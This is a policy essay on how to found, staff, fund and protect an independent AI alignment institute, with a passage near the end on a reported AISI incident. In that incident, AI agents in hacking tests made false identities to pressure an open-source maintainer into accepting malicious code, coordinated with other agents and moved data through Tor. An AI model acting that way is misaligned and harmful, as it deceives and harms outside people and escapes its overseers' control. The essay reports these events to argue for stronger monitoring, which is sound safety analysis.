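The Max Planck Society divides its scientists into three sections: biology and medicine; chemistry, physics and technology; and the human sciences. According to the society, the sections prepare the Senate's decisions on appointing new members and on opening or closing institutes and departments. Its *Scientific Staff* also mentions a perspective commission, which, judging by its name, considers which fields a section should enter. This stage assumes that established scientists can recognise a promising new field and know which section it belongs to. A machine-learning researcher would presumably go to chemistry, physics and technology, whereas someone who shared LaCroix's view might fit better in the human sciences. The choice of section could therefore settle part of the disagreement before anyone is nominated.

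The section then sets up a commission to examine candidates. Representatives elected by the scientific staff may sit on it, so the directors do not decide entirely among themselves. Candidates are easier to compare when they have worked on similar problems. In alignment, the commission might have to compare one candidate's theorem about training with another's experiment on a chatbot.

According to *Scientific Members and Emeriti*, the Max Planck Society's selection process also involves the best internal and external experts in the field. This assumes that the society can tell who the best experts are. In a field of rival schools that is circular, because the society would have to know which school does the best work before it could choose the best judges. The boundary of the field is also uncertain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111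 AI experts that separated safety researchers from academics and people in industry and asked how familiar they were with safety research. A commission would have to decide which of these groups count as an alignment researcher's peers.

The section considers the experts' recommendation and prepares the decision. Most of its members work on other subjects, so they have to assume that agreement among the experts reflects the candidate's quality. If the experts all came from one school of thought, the chemists in the section would be unlikely to notice.

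The Max Planck Society's Senate makes the final decision, and ministers cannot outvote the scientists there (Max Planck Society, *Senate*). This protects the choice from politics as long as the scientists recommending a candidate agree. If they were divided, the senators would have to choose between schools of thought, and they are no better equipped to do that than a minister.

A successful candidate may stay for decades. The Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974) give a director the right and the duty to manage the area assigned on appointment. The rules also include a time limit on directorships, but scientific membership of the society lasts until retirement age. A director who arrived at 40 and kept the post until then could serve for 25 years or more. ChatGPT is only four years old, and in a field that changes this quickly, the evidence available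 at appointment may well not remain a good guide to a director's work for that long.

The society can answer most of these doubts by pointing out that it does not have to endorse a candidate's programme. Even when it wants to establish a new field, it looks for scientists whose earlier work shows originality and ability (Max Planck Society, 2019). A commission then has to agree only on ability. If a cryptographer has proved several surprising theorems, even people who doubt that cryptography will help with alignment can see that she is good.

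Judging candidates by ability makes the lack of a paradigm less serious, but it favours newcomers from older sciences, where ability is easiest to recognise. Half the referees may consider the record of someone who has spent ten years on alignment irrelevant. A commission would also still have to choose between equally able candidates with opposite programmes.

Max Planck's sections consist of scientists whom the society appointed earlier, but a new institute would have no such scientists. A minister could name the founding committee, but that would give the minister a large influence over who became the first directors. It would be better for a national academy of sciences to name the committee. The government could also place the institute inside an existing research society and use that society's procedures from the start.

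### Reviewers disagree in established sciences too

A shared paradigm may help less than one would expect. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application, in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

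The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* quotes Pier as saying individual reviewers were very consistent in their own judgments. They differed from one another in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2022) argues that some disagreement of this kind is legitimate, because scientists in the same discipline can interpret and apply the same criteria differently even during normal science.

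However, all 25 applications had already won funding. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examines inter-rater reliability, which measures how far differences in scores reflect differences between the applications rather than between the reviewers. The estimate for Pier's sample was zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.14). But the sample came from roughly the best 18 per cent of applications, which differed little in quality, so most of the variation in scores had to come from the reviewers. When Erosheva and colleagues analysed the full range, using 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another American organisation, reliability was above 0.6. Reviewers could separate strong applications from weak ones, even if they could not rank the strong ones.

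Other studies have found similar results. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the poorer applications 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33 to 35 per cent of the time. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject agreed slightly less than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

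Results vary between funders. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives several reliability estimates of about 0.2 for a single reviewer and one of 0.80, and *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants. Adding reviewers also improves reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that, at the levels typical of earlier studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Alignment is a small field, so it would be difficult to find 15 referees who had never worked with the candidate or for a competitor.

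A shortlist for a directorship resembles the applications that Pier studied, because the weak candidates have already been eliminated. A committee will probably be good at drawing up the list and much worse at choosing from it. This may do little harm with medical grants, since two excellent proposals are both worth funding, but two excellent alignment researchers could take a department in opposite directions for twenty years. The comparison is imperfect because a Max Planck commission can examine a whole career and learn more than it would from a grant application.

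Discussion within a committee can produce agreement that other committees wouldn't share. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement among reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but it was −0.05 between panels, so a different panel would have chosen differently. If one committee appointed all of an institute's directors, its particular taste could shape the whole institute, even if its members were unanimous.

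### Choosing without agreement

An institute could avoid deciding which school is right by appointing several directors who disagree. One might look for mathematical guarantees about training, another might study how networks work internally, and a third might assume that alignment will sometimes fail and study how to limit the damage. The panel results suggest that separate committees should each choose one director. The founders would still have to decide which schools to include, but wrongly leaving one out would be a smaller mistake than backing only one school that turns out to be wrong.

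Ending a failing programme would be harder. Rival directors understand each other's work best, but they compete for the same budget. They may condemn a colleague too quickly, or spare one who will soon be assessing them. An outside board could instead ask every director at the start which results would persuade them to give up, then revisit the answers a few years later. Saying in advance what would count against an idea is often easier than describing success. If the board recommended closure, the money should go to a new director, so that the remaining directors gain nothing from a colleague's failure.

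Fixed first terms would limit the harm from a bad appointment. After seven years, for instance, a programme would end unless the board renewed it, so nobody would have to take the unpleasant step of closing it. But the board would face the same disagreement in year six that the committee faced at the start, and a director who knew this might spend years five and six on work that everyone would recognise as good. If renewal took a majority vote, divisive programmes would lose out to moderately popular ones. Circuit analysis, which some respondents in O'Brien's survey rated very highly and others very poorly, might lose such a vote. A board could instead renew a programme when a substantial minority of its members thought it exceptional, though it would then keep some bad ones too.

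Another option is to start with junior group leaders and appoint directors later. Max Planck already has junior-led groups working on alignment in Tübingen. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a non-profit AI research company, recruits principal investigators who also become independent group leaders at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Maksym Andriushchenko, Maximilian Dax and Sahar Abdelnabi all joined on these terms (Tübingen AI Center, *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*). Andriushchenko leads a group on AI safety and alignment. Jonas Geiping leads another on safety- and efficiency-aligned learning, and he studies how people can manipulate models, for example by poisoning their training data (TWIML AI, *Jonas Geiping*).

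This arrangement let Max Planck take in alignment research without deciding whether the subject deserved a director. A small group costs less than a department, and a junior researcher can build a reputation in the meantime. Andriushchenko was one of three chapter leads of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a group fails, the institute can let it end and offer the place to someone else. The disadvantage is that junior researchers need a next job, so they have good reason to choose problems that senior people already respect and that give publishable results within a few years. An institute made up only of such groups would probably neglect the slow theoretical work that most needs public support.

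Programme managers would have less freedom but would make failure easier to see. ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, hires managers for a few years at a time. A manager picks a problem, pays outside teams to work on it and stops paying those that miss their targets. CFG's programme directors would work in much the same way. This suits the parts of alignment where researchers already agree on what good work is. A manager could reasonably give a team two years to build a test for deception that other laboratories can reproduce. A team asked for a theory of why networks deceive by the same date would probably claim to have one even if it did not.

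Finally, the committee could include referees from nearby sciences such as statistics, cryptography and experimental psychology. They have less at stake in disputes between alignment schools, and the grant studies suggest that using fewer specialists would not reduce agreement. They would catch programmes that fail through bad work, since a cryptographer can find an error in a proof and a psychologist can notice that an experiment lacked a control group. They would be much less likely to catch a programme that produces correct theorems about systems unlike any that companies build, and they may prefer candidates who resemble themselves. An institute would also need alignment researchers on the board to judge whether the work was relevant.

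The methods are easy to combine. An institute could start with two or three directors on fixed first terms, each chosen by a different committee with some members from related sciences, and run several junior groups alongside them. It could leave managed programmes to an agency like ARIA.

### How much does variety help?

If each approach to alignment has a 20 per cent chance of proving fruitful, independently of the others, a single director pursuing one approach has a 20 per cent chance of success. With two directors pursuing different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. With five, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

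Now suppose the five directors belong to one school of thought and all rely on the same idea. If the idea is wrong, they all fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20 per cent. The institute has paid for four more departments and is no more likely to find an approach that works, although it will learn more if the idea is right.

Five independent directors and five from a single school both produce one fruitful programme on average. But the single school produces five successes a fifth of the time and none otherwise, so choosing directors with different approaches makes it less likely that every programme fails. This matters a lot if one good approach is enough because everybody else can adopt it.

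But five directors would have to share the budget, and less money may lower each one's chance of success. Five independent programmes are at least as likely to produce one success as a single programme with a 20 per cent chance, provided that each has at least a 4.4 per cent chance. Splitting the budget can therefore work as well as funding one programme, even if it greatly lowers each programme's chance. If an approach needs a large experiment that a fifth of the budget won't cover, though, its chance falls to zero, and funding five such programmes would achieve nothing.

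Approaches can also fail for the same reason, in which case having several gives less protection. Suppose all five need one company's permission to use its frontier models, and there is an even chance of getting it. Each approach has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding with access and none without, so its overall chance is 20 per cent. If the approaches succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67 per cent, but because they all depend on the same permission, it is 46 per cent.

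The calculation's biggest weakness is the 20 per cent figure, which nobody can estimate. The true figure for a given approach might be 2 per cent or 40, and the approach that eventually works may be one no candidate has thought of. The calculation also assumes that people will recognise success, which is uncertain in a field without shared standards. It is still a useful guide for appointing a fifth director, because it draws attention to whether that person would fail for the same reasons as the other four.

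### Candidates with ties to developers

Many plausible candidates, Irving among them, have worked for a developer or taken its money. Maksym Andriushchenko's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentions safety work with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, and doctoral fellowships from Google and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). His profile at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, describes close collaboration with industry. He has done red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) for OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind and xAI have used benchmarks he helped write.

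None of this shows that his research favours the companies. A red-teamer's job is to find faults in the companies' models. A rule against all past ties would exclude him, Irving and many of the people who have first-hand knowledge of frontier models, and would leave the institute with directors who know the models mostly from reading about them.

Ties that continue after the appointment are more serious. A director with shares in a developer would lose money by publishing a result that damaged the company, and a director with a part-time company post could lose the salary. An institute could allow dual appointments, as Ho and colleagues suggest, for some staff but forbid them for directors, who decide what to study and publish. It could also require directors to declare past employment and funding, sell their shares in developers, and stay out of assessments of a former employer's models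 for a few years.

The same rules should apply to the people who choose the directors. Referees who work for a developer may know a candidate's research better than anyone, but the candidate might one day investigate that developer's models. The committee could take written advice from such referees without giving them a vote.

Declarations of interest would not reveal a shared way of thinking, because people can keep the ideas they picked up at a company long after they have left it and sold their shares. If five directors had worked for the same developer and all learned there which problems matter, the institute's chance of finding a fruitful approach would be closer to 20 per cent than to 67, even though they may look like independent appointments.

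## Would it survive a change of government?

Rules about directors' ties to developers don't protect a director whom a politician can dismiss anyway. In April 2026 the American institute lost its new head after four days, reportedly because he had once worked for Anthropic. Politicians intervened several times at the American and British institutes in 2025 and 2026, mostly without a change in the governing party. An outside institute would therefore need protection from the government that founded it as well as from the next one.

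### The American institute

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) argues that this completely changed the institute's mission from safety to deregulation, and adds that the Commerce Secretary called the earlier mission "censorship".

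The administration had changed the institute's stated purpose, but the testing continued and much of the technical work was still about safety. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that in 2026 CAISI's scientists were examining unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. They also studied whether hostile actors could use models to help make chemical or biological weapons, or tamper with the data used to train American systems.

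The more serious trouble came in 2026, under the same president. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

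The Commerce Department gave a blander account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. If the Post is right, officials objected to Burns's former employer, not his research. They could have dealt with an ordinary conflict of interest by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic.

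Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so his departure is weak evidence of political interference. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November. In July, before Fall resigned, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and left CAISI off the list of participants.

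CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why, ABC News reported. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the halt to an order from officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and links that order to a presidential decree of 2 June that moved evaluations towards a classified process. The Standing is a little-known site, so its explanation is much less certain than the halt itself.

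The second renaming seems to have changed only the name. In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST also renamed its general web page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), which still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards.

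A change in who supervises the staff could matter much more. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the institute. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

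By late November, one of those two posts was changing hands. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a new national cyber director. Clayton was already coordinating the government's AI policy.

Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the institute, which has a budget of only $10 million a year, more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Because CAISSI no longer publishes, outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened.

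The 2024 election explains the first renaming. Burns's removal, the end of publication and the plan to move staff came later, under the same administration that had already reshaped the institute to suit itself.

### The British institute

AISI has operated under three prime ministers from two parties. Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited it in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026.

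Starmer's government at first seemed likely to make AISI more independent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper based on consultations with industry, academics and civil society, cites media reports of a planned AI bill that would have turned AISI into an arm's-length body like ARIA. The Tony Blair Institute supported this and wanted a law to give AISI "operational freedom and limited political control", but no regulatory powers, because companies might trust a regulator less.

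The paper also cited an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as a warning. It was supposed to become independent but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute thought made it less effective. AISI seems to be going the same way. No bill had made it independent by December 2026. That month 10 Downing Street promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention AISI's legal status.

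The government changed AISI's direction without a new law. Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announcing the change in Munich on 14 February 2025 and explaining it to Parliament in a written statement ten days later. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He had also set up a team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

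The change affected some of AISI's work, although ministers played it down. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the science ministry (DSIT), Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. But the same press release announced the criminal misuse team, which would look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also left bias, part of AISI's original task, to other programmes in his department.

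Alignment and control remained on the agenda. Kyle's letter cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, on the possibility that some risks would come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. AISI later ran the Alignment Project and warned Burnham about recursive self-improvement. It also measured how fast AI systems were improving at hacking. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that the length of cyber tasks the systems could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months.

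The renaming did not visibly hurt AISI's budget either. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and it now spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In 2026 the Budget put another £500 million into a package covering frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI, and the list suggests that much of it will go elsewhere.

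Burnham's support developed quickly and could fade. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. He took personal charge of the subject about four months later, after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter.

### Are government institutes politically fragile?

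Wallsten argues that governments can sustain serious analytical institutions for decades, but that new ones are politically fragile. He says the American institute was "dismantled and repurposed" and the British one suffered "a similar fate". He makes this argument while proposing an independent institution for research into AI governance.

The British half of his argument, that AISI met a similar fate, is weak. His evidence is that Kyle renamed AISI, which signalled a narrower scope. But AISI kept its research on loss of control. By late 2026 it was the world's best-funded agency of its kind, and the Prime Minister was quoting its letter in public.

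Wallsten also overstated the American case in March 2026, when CAISI was still testing models and publishing results. But within eight months CAISI had lost two directors and stopped publishing, and the White House was reportedly planning to move three of its senior officials. Those events support his claim better than the evidence he had when he wrote.

Both institutes are only about three years old, so their history can't settle the question. It seems that both depend on political favour and that only AISI has kept it. AISI's staff helped earn that favour by being useful to ministers, which gives the institute some protection. An institute that spent six years on the theory of neural networks would find it harder to protect itself this way.

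No British government has turned against AISI. Starmer and Burnham both wanted a strong institute, though Starmer's minister wanted a somewhat different one. The American case is a better guide to what a hostile or careless government could do, and British law would allow a minister to do most of the same things.

### A charity with one main funder

If the problem is dependence on a ministry, the obvious remedy is a separate legal body, such as the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015 as a charity with its own board of trustees. In 2024 the council awarded it £100 million over five years.

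In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted defence and national security to become the core of its work, and suggested that its executives should have a relevant background. He also said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. As a minister he could not order the trustees of a charity to do any of this, but he could put much of the institute's funding at risk if they refused.

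In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its government funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation in September, and the institute said it would do more defence work.

Kyle's letter was only one of the causes. Before he wrote, the institute counted defence among its three priorities and was cutting jobs and projects. In late 2024, more than 90 of its staff had declared they had lost confidence in its leaders, and outside critics had complained that it missed the rise of large language models. A government is also entitled to ask what it gets for £100 million.

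Still, Kyle got much of what he asked for without cutting the grant, which shows that a separate legal form achieves little on its own. Trustees have a duty to act in the charity's interest, and if one funder pays most of the bills, they may conclude in good faith that its interest lies in doing what the funder wants.

### A founding statute

A law could protect the institute better than charity status, because it can limit what a minister may do. The closest British precedent is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which created ARIA. The Act sets out the agency's name and functions, so a minister cannot change them by announcement alone. A minister may dissolve the agency by regulations, but not in the first ten years, which end in February 2032.

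The Act is less strict about people. The minister chose the first chief executive, but ARIA appoints later ones. The minister also appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive board members. A minister who wanted to remove somebody like Burns would therefore need the help of a chair appointed by a minister, which is slower and more visible than a telephone call from the White House. A law for an alignment institute could go further and let a national academy appoint the chair.

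The Act also lets the minister give ARIA any directions he or she considers necessary or expedient for national security. ARIA funds research in many fields, and most of them would rarely prompt such a direction. At an alignment institute, almost any finding about a dangerous model could qualify, so the institute might have to stop publishing, as CAISI did, if a minister used the same clause. The clause would do less damage if the minister had to report each direction to a parliamentary committee and could withhold only specific material.

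The Act allows the minister to fund ARIA but does not require it, so a government could comply with the Act and still leave the agency with nothing to spend.

Congress could also write the American institute into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the institute, but its director would still work for the Commerce Department, so the change would probably not have saved Burns.

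### Money that a minister cannot easily withdraw

The Alan Turing Institute had the kind of multi-year core grant that admirers of the Max Planck Society recommend, and Kyle put pressure on the institute about a year into it. A five-year grant protects this year's salaries, but directors who want to hire people for four-year projects start to worry about renewal long before the grant ends.

A rolling grant would help: each year the government would add another year, so the institute would always have between four and five years of funding ahead of it. Under an ordinary five-year grant, it has two and a half years on average and less than one in the final year. A hostile minister could stop adding years, but the directors would then have at least four years to find other money or wait for another minister. But Parliament approves spending year by year, so even a rolling grant would largely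 be a promise.

Having several public funders makes the institute less vulnerable to any one of them withdrawing. If five governments each paid a fifth of the budget, losing one would shrink the institute but not close it. With two equal funders, as at the Max Planck Society, losing one would be a disaster, though the other could keep a smaller institute open. Canadian and Australian public bodies already support the Alignment Project alongside the British government, so a jointly funded institute is plausible. But each funder would probably want something in return, and in a recession they might all cut their funding at once.

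An endowment is the strongest financial protection. Wallsten wants one that the donor cannot take back, and cites the $280 million that Meta put into a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions. The institution he proposes would have about 14 scholars and cost $12 million a year. If it spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, a common rule of thumb, it would need an endowment of $300 million.

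An institute with AISI's annual budget of £66 million would need an endowment of £1.65 billion, assuming a yield of 4% a year. At the same rate, the £500 million in Burnham's package would yield £20 million a year, which was the size of the Alan Turing Institute's core grant. A government could make an institute of that size permanently independent by paying 25 years of grants up front. Few finance ministers would agree to pay so far in advance, and if the institute's computing costs rose, it would have to ask for more money, which would give ministers their influence back.

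The endowment would also have to belong to the institute. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks including AI, in April 2024. According to Wallsten, the reason was that it had become better known than its host department and did not fit the university's rules for managing staff and degree programmes, not that its work was poor or it lacked money. A large endowment controlled by the university might therefore not have saved it.

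### A treaty

Several governments could found the institute by treaty, as happened with CERN. No single minister could then rename it, redirect it or replace its director, and it would not close if one country left. This would have been the best legal protection against the events of 2025 and 2026.

A treaty body would also be the slowest to arrange. AISI existed within months of Sunak's meeting with the company heads. For a treaty body, governments would have to agree on a site, who pays what and who sits on the council, and Wallsten expects political battles over these questions in any "CERN for AI". He points out that a treaty body can still depend on voluntary payments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for part of its work.

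Starting an institute inside a ministry and making it independent later has not worked so far in Britain. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never got the independence it was waiting for, and AISI has been waiting since at least 2024. Once an institute is useful to ministers, they have less reason to give up control of it. A statute and a rolling grant from the first day would protect the institute less than a treaty would, but one government could provide both quickly, and other governments could join later.

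None of these arrangements would bind a government that neither funds the institute nor signs the treaty. British law could not have stopped the White House from asking developers to withhold models from AISI in September 2026.

### Does this remove democratic control?

A government that pays for research on a subject as important as AI might reasonably expect to direct that research. Sunak told The New York Times that checking the companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions", and Burnham has said that elected governments must shape the future of AI. An institute that no minister can redirect could waste public money for years, or use its reputation to push policies that nobody voted for.

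Wallsten gives the RAND Corporation as a serious example, even though he admires it. This American research organisation, founded with government money after the Second World War, developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. By his account, it also had enormous influence without democratic oversight, and its assumption that people behave rationally contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam. He also warns that public bodies that last long enough become almost impossible to reform or close.

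Political direction can also improve an institute. Kyle's criminal misuse team works on a problem that most voters would consider urgent and that scientists might not have chosen on their own.

An alignment institute would make no rules. If it concluded that a training method was unsafe, ministers could ignore the finding, and only Parliament or a regulator could ban the method. Elected politicians would still decide whether to found the institute and would set its broad mission and budget. They would give up the power to remove a director within a week or to stop a report because they disliked it.

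That power is not especially democratic in any case. Most of what the public knows about why Burns left comes from anonymous sources, and members of Congress had to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing. Voters can hardly judge a decision that the government does not explain. An institute that had to publish its findings and answer to a parliamentary committee might be more accountable to elected representatives than one that reports informally to the White House, even if it were less obedient to the people in office.

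This reply works only if the institute limits itself to research. If it also decided which models were safe to release, or wrote binding standards, it would have power over companies and the public, and ministers should be able to overrule it. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to stay out of regulation mainly to preserve the companies' trust, but the same separation would make the new institute's independence easier to defend. AISI could continue to do testing for the government and draft standards.

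An independent institute might also do bad work. Wallsten suggests that his institution should be ready to revise or abandon its design if it has not demonstrably influenced any decision by a government, regulator or company after five years. Five years may be too short for alignment theory, and influence is a poor measure because a developer might ignore a correct result that was expensive to apply. ARIA's ten years are more suitable. After that, ministers could close the institute, but only once outside scientists had reviewed its work in public and Parliament had voted.

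## What would security rules and the national interest demand of it?

Even under a founding statute like ARIA's, a minister could still intervene in an alignment institute on grounds of national security. He or she could want four things:

- the institute guards its models and secrets against theft;
- the state vets its staff;
- the institute withholds some of its findings;
- its researchers work on problems that the state chooses.

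Guarding models mostly costs a director money and convenience. Vetting, secrecy and assigned topics take away decisions that a Max Planck director normally makes.

### Guarding the models

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model with nobody watching. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are built into the weights. A thief could remove these safeguards and pass the altered model on. The agenda ranks protection against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

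Most discussion of weight security uses the five security levels defined in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report also recommends defences that would roughly achieve each level. The table adds a rough estimate, which is not RAND's, of what an ordinary university campus could manage.

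| Level | Attackers it should stop | Could a campus reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Yes, with a good IT department |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Only in a closed-off part |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Probably not |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the same states | No |

Insiders are the main security problem for a campus. Universities let in students, visitors and their laptops, and few academics would want to work at one that didn't. To reach level 3, an institute would have to keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored machines, give very few people access to them, and watch those people. It could apply these rules to one locked computer cluster and leave the rest of the building open.

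Level 5 would affect the building itself. Engineers have begun to write a detailed standard for level 5, starting with construction, hardware and other things that take years to arrange. They want the level to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and think some of the measures may need a government's help. No research institute could reach it alone, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American AI systems there.

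Most alignment research doesn't need the highest levels of security, which matter only if the institute holds a copy of a closed frontier model or trains one itself. Mathematical work involves no model weights, anyone can download the weights of an open model, and researchers who use a model through its developer's interface leave the weights with the developer. A developer that lent the institute a copy of a closed model would presumably require security at least as strong as its own.

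Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, notes and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a screen a visitor sees. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and adds five levels. RAND calls the new framework descriptive, so a government or institute would still have to decide how much protection it wants.

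Alignment researchers would produce this kind of knowledge all the time. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better military system. If a government treated every such method as a secret, directors could not hold an open seminar, which would restrict them far more than having to keep the computer room locked.

### When the danger comes from the institute

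An institute that runs frontier models faces a risk of theft, but it can also harm people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI learned this in July 2026.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test how well AI agents can hack. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without being asked to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

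In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The agents used internet access that AISI had given them rather than breaking out of their test environment, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it within the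 rules.

The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI received its first alert only on 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it says it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It is now adding live monitoring that can block an agent, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

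A new alignment institute would have less experience than AISI and would want to run similar experiments. To test whether a model deceives people under pressure, a researcher gives it a difficult goal, removes some safeguards and makes the test environment realistic. Those conditions also make an accident more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents of their own in the same period, despite having much larger security budgets than any institute would.

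The Max Planck Society's guidance on AI research, *Verantwortungsvolle Erforschung und Entwicklung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), asks scientists to consider whether people could lose control of a system they study. It suggests monitoring and emergency shutdown, but leaves researchers mainly responsible for setting limits. AISI's experience suggests that this trusts researchers too much, because the security team's monitoring caught the problem, not the people running the test. An alignment institute should have a safety officer who can stop any run and does not report to the director in charge of the experiment.

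An officer who decided how to run experiments safely, but not which questions to study, would take little freedom from a director. An overcautious officer could still do harm by banning internet access altogether, which could make tests obviously artificial. A model that behaves well in such a test may not behave well elsewhere, and the institute would exist partly to study that difference.

### Who may work there

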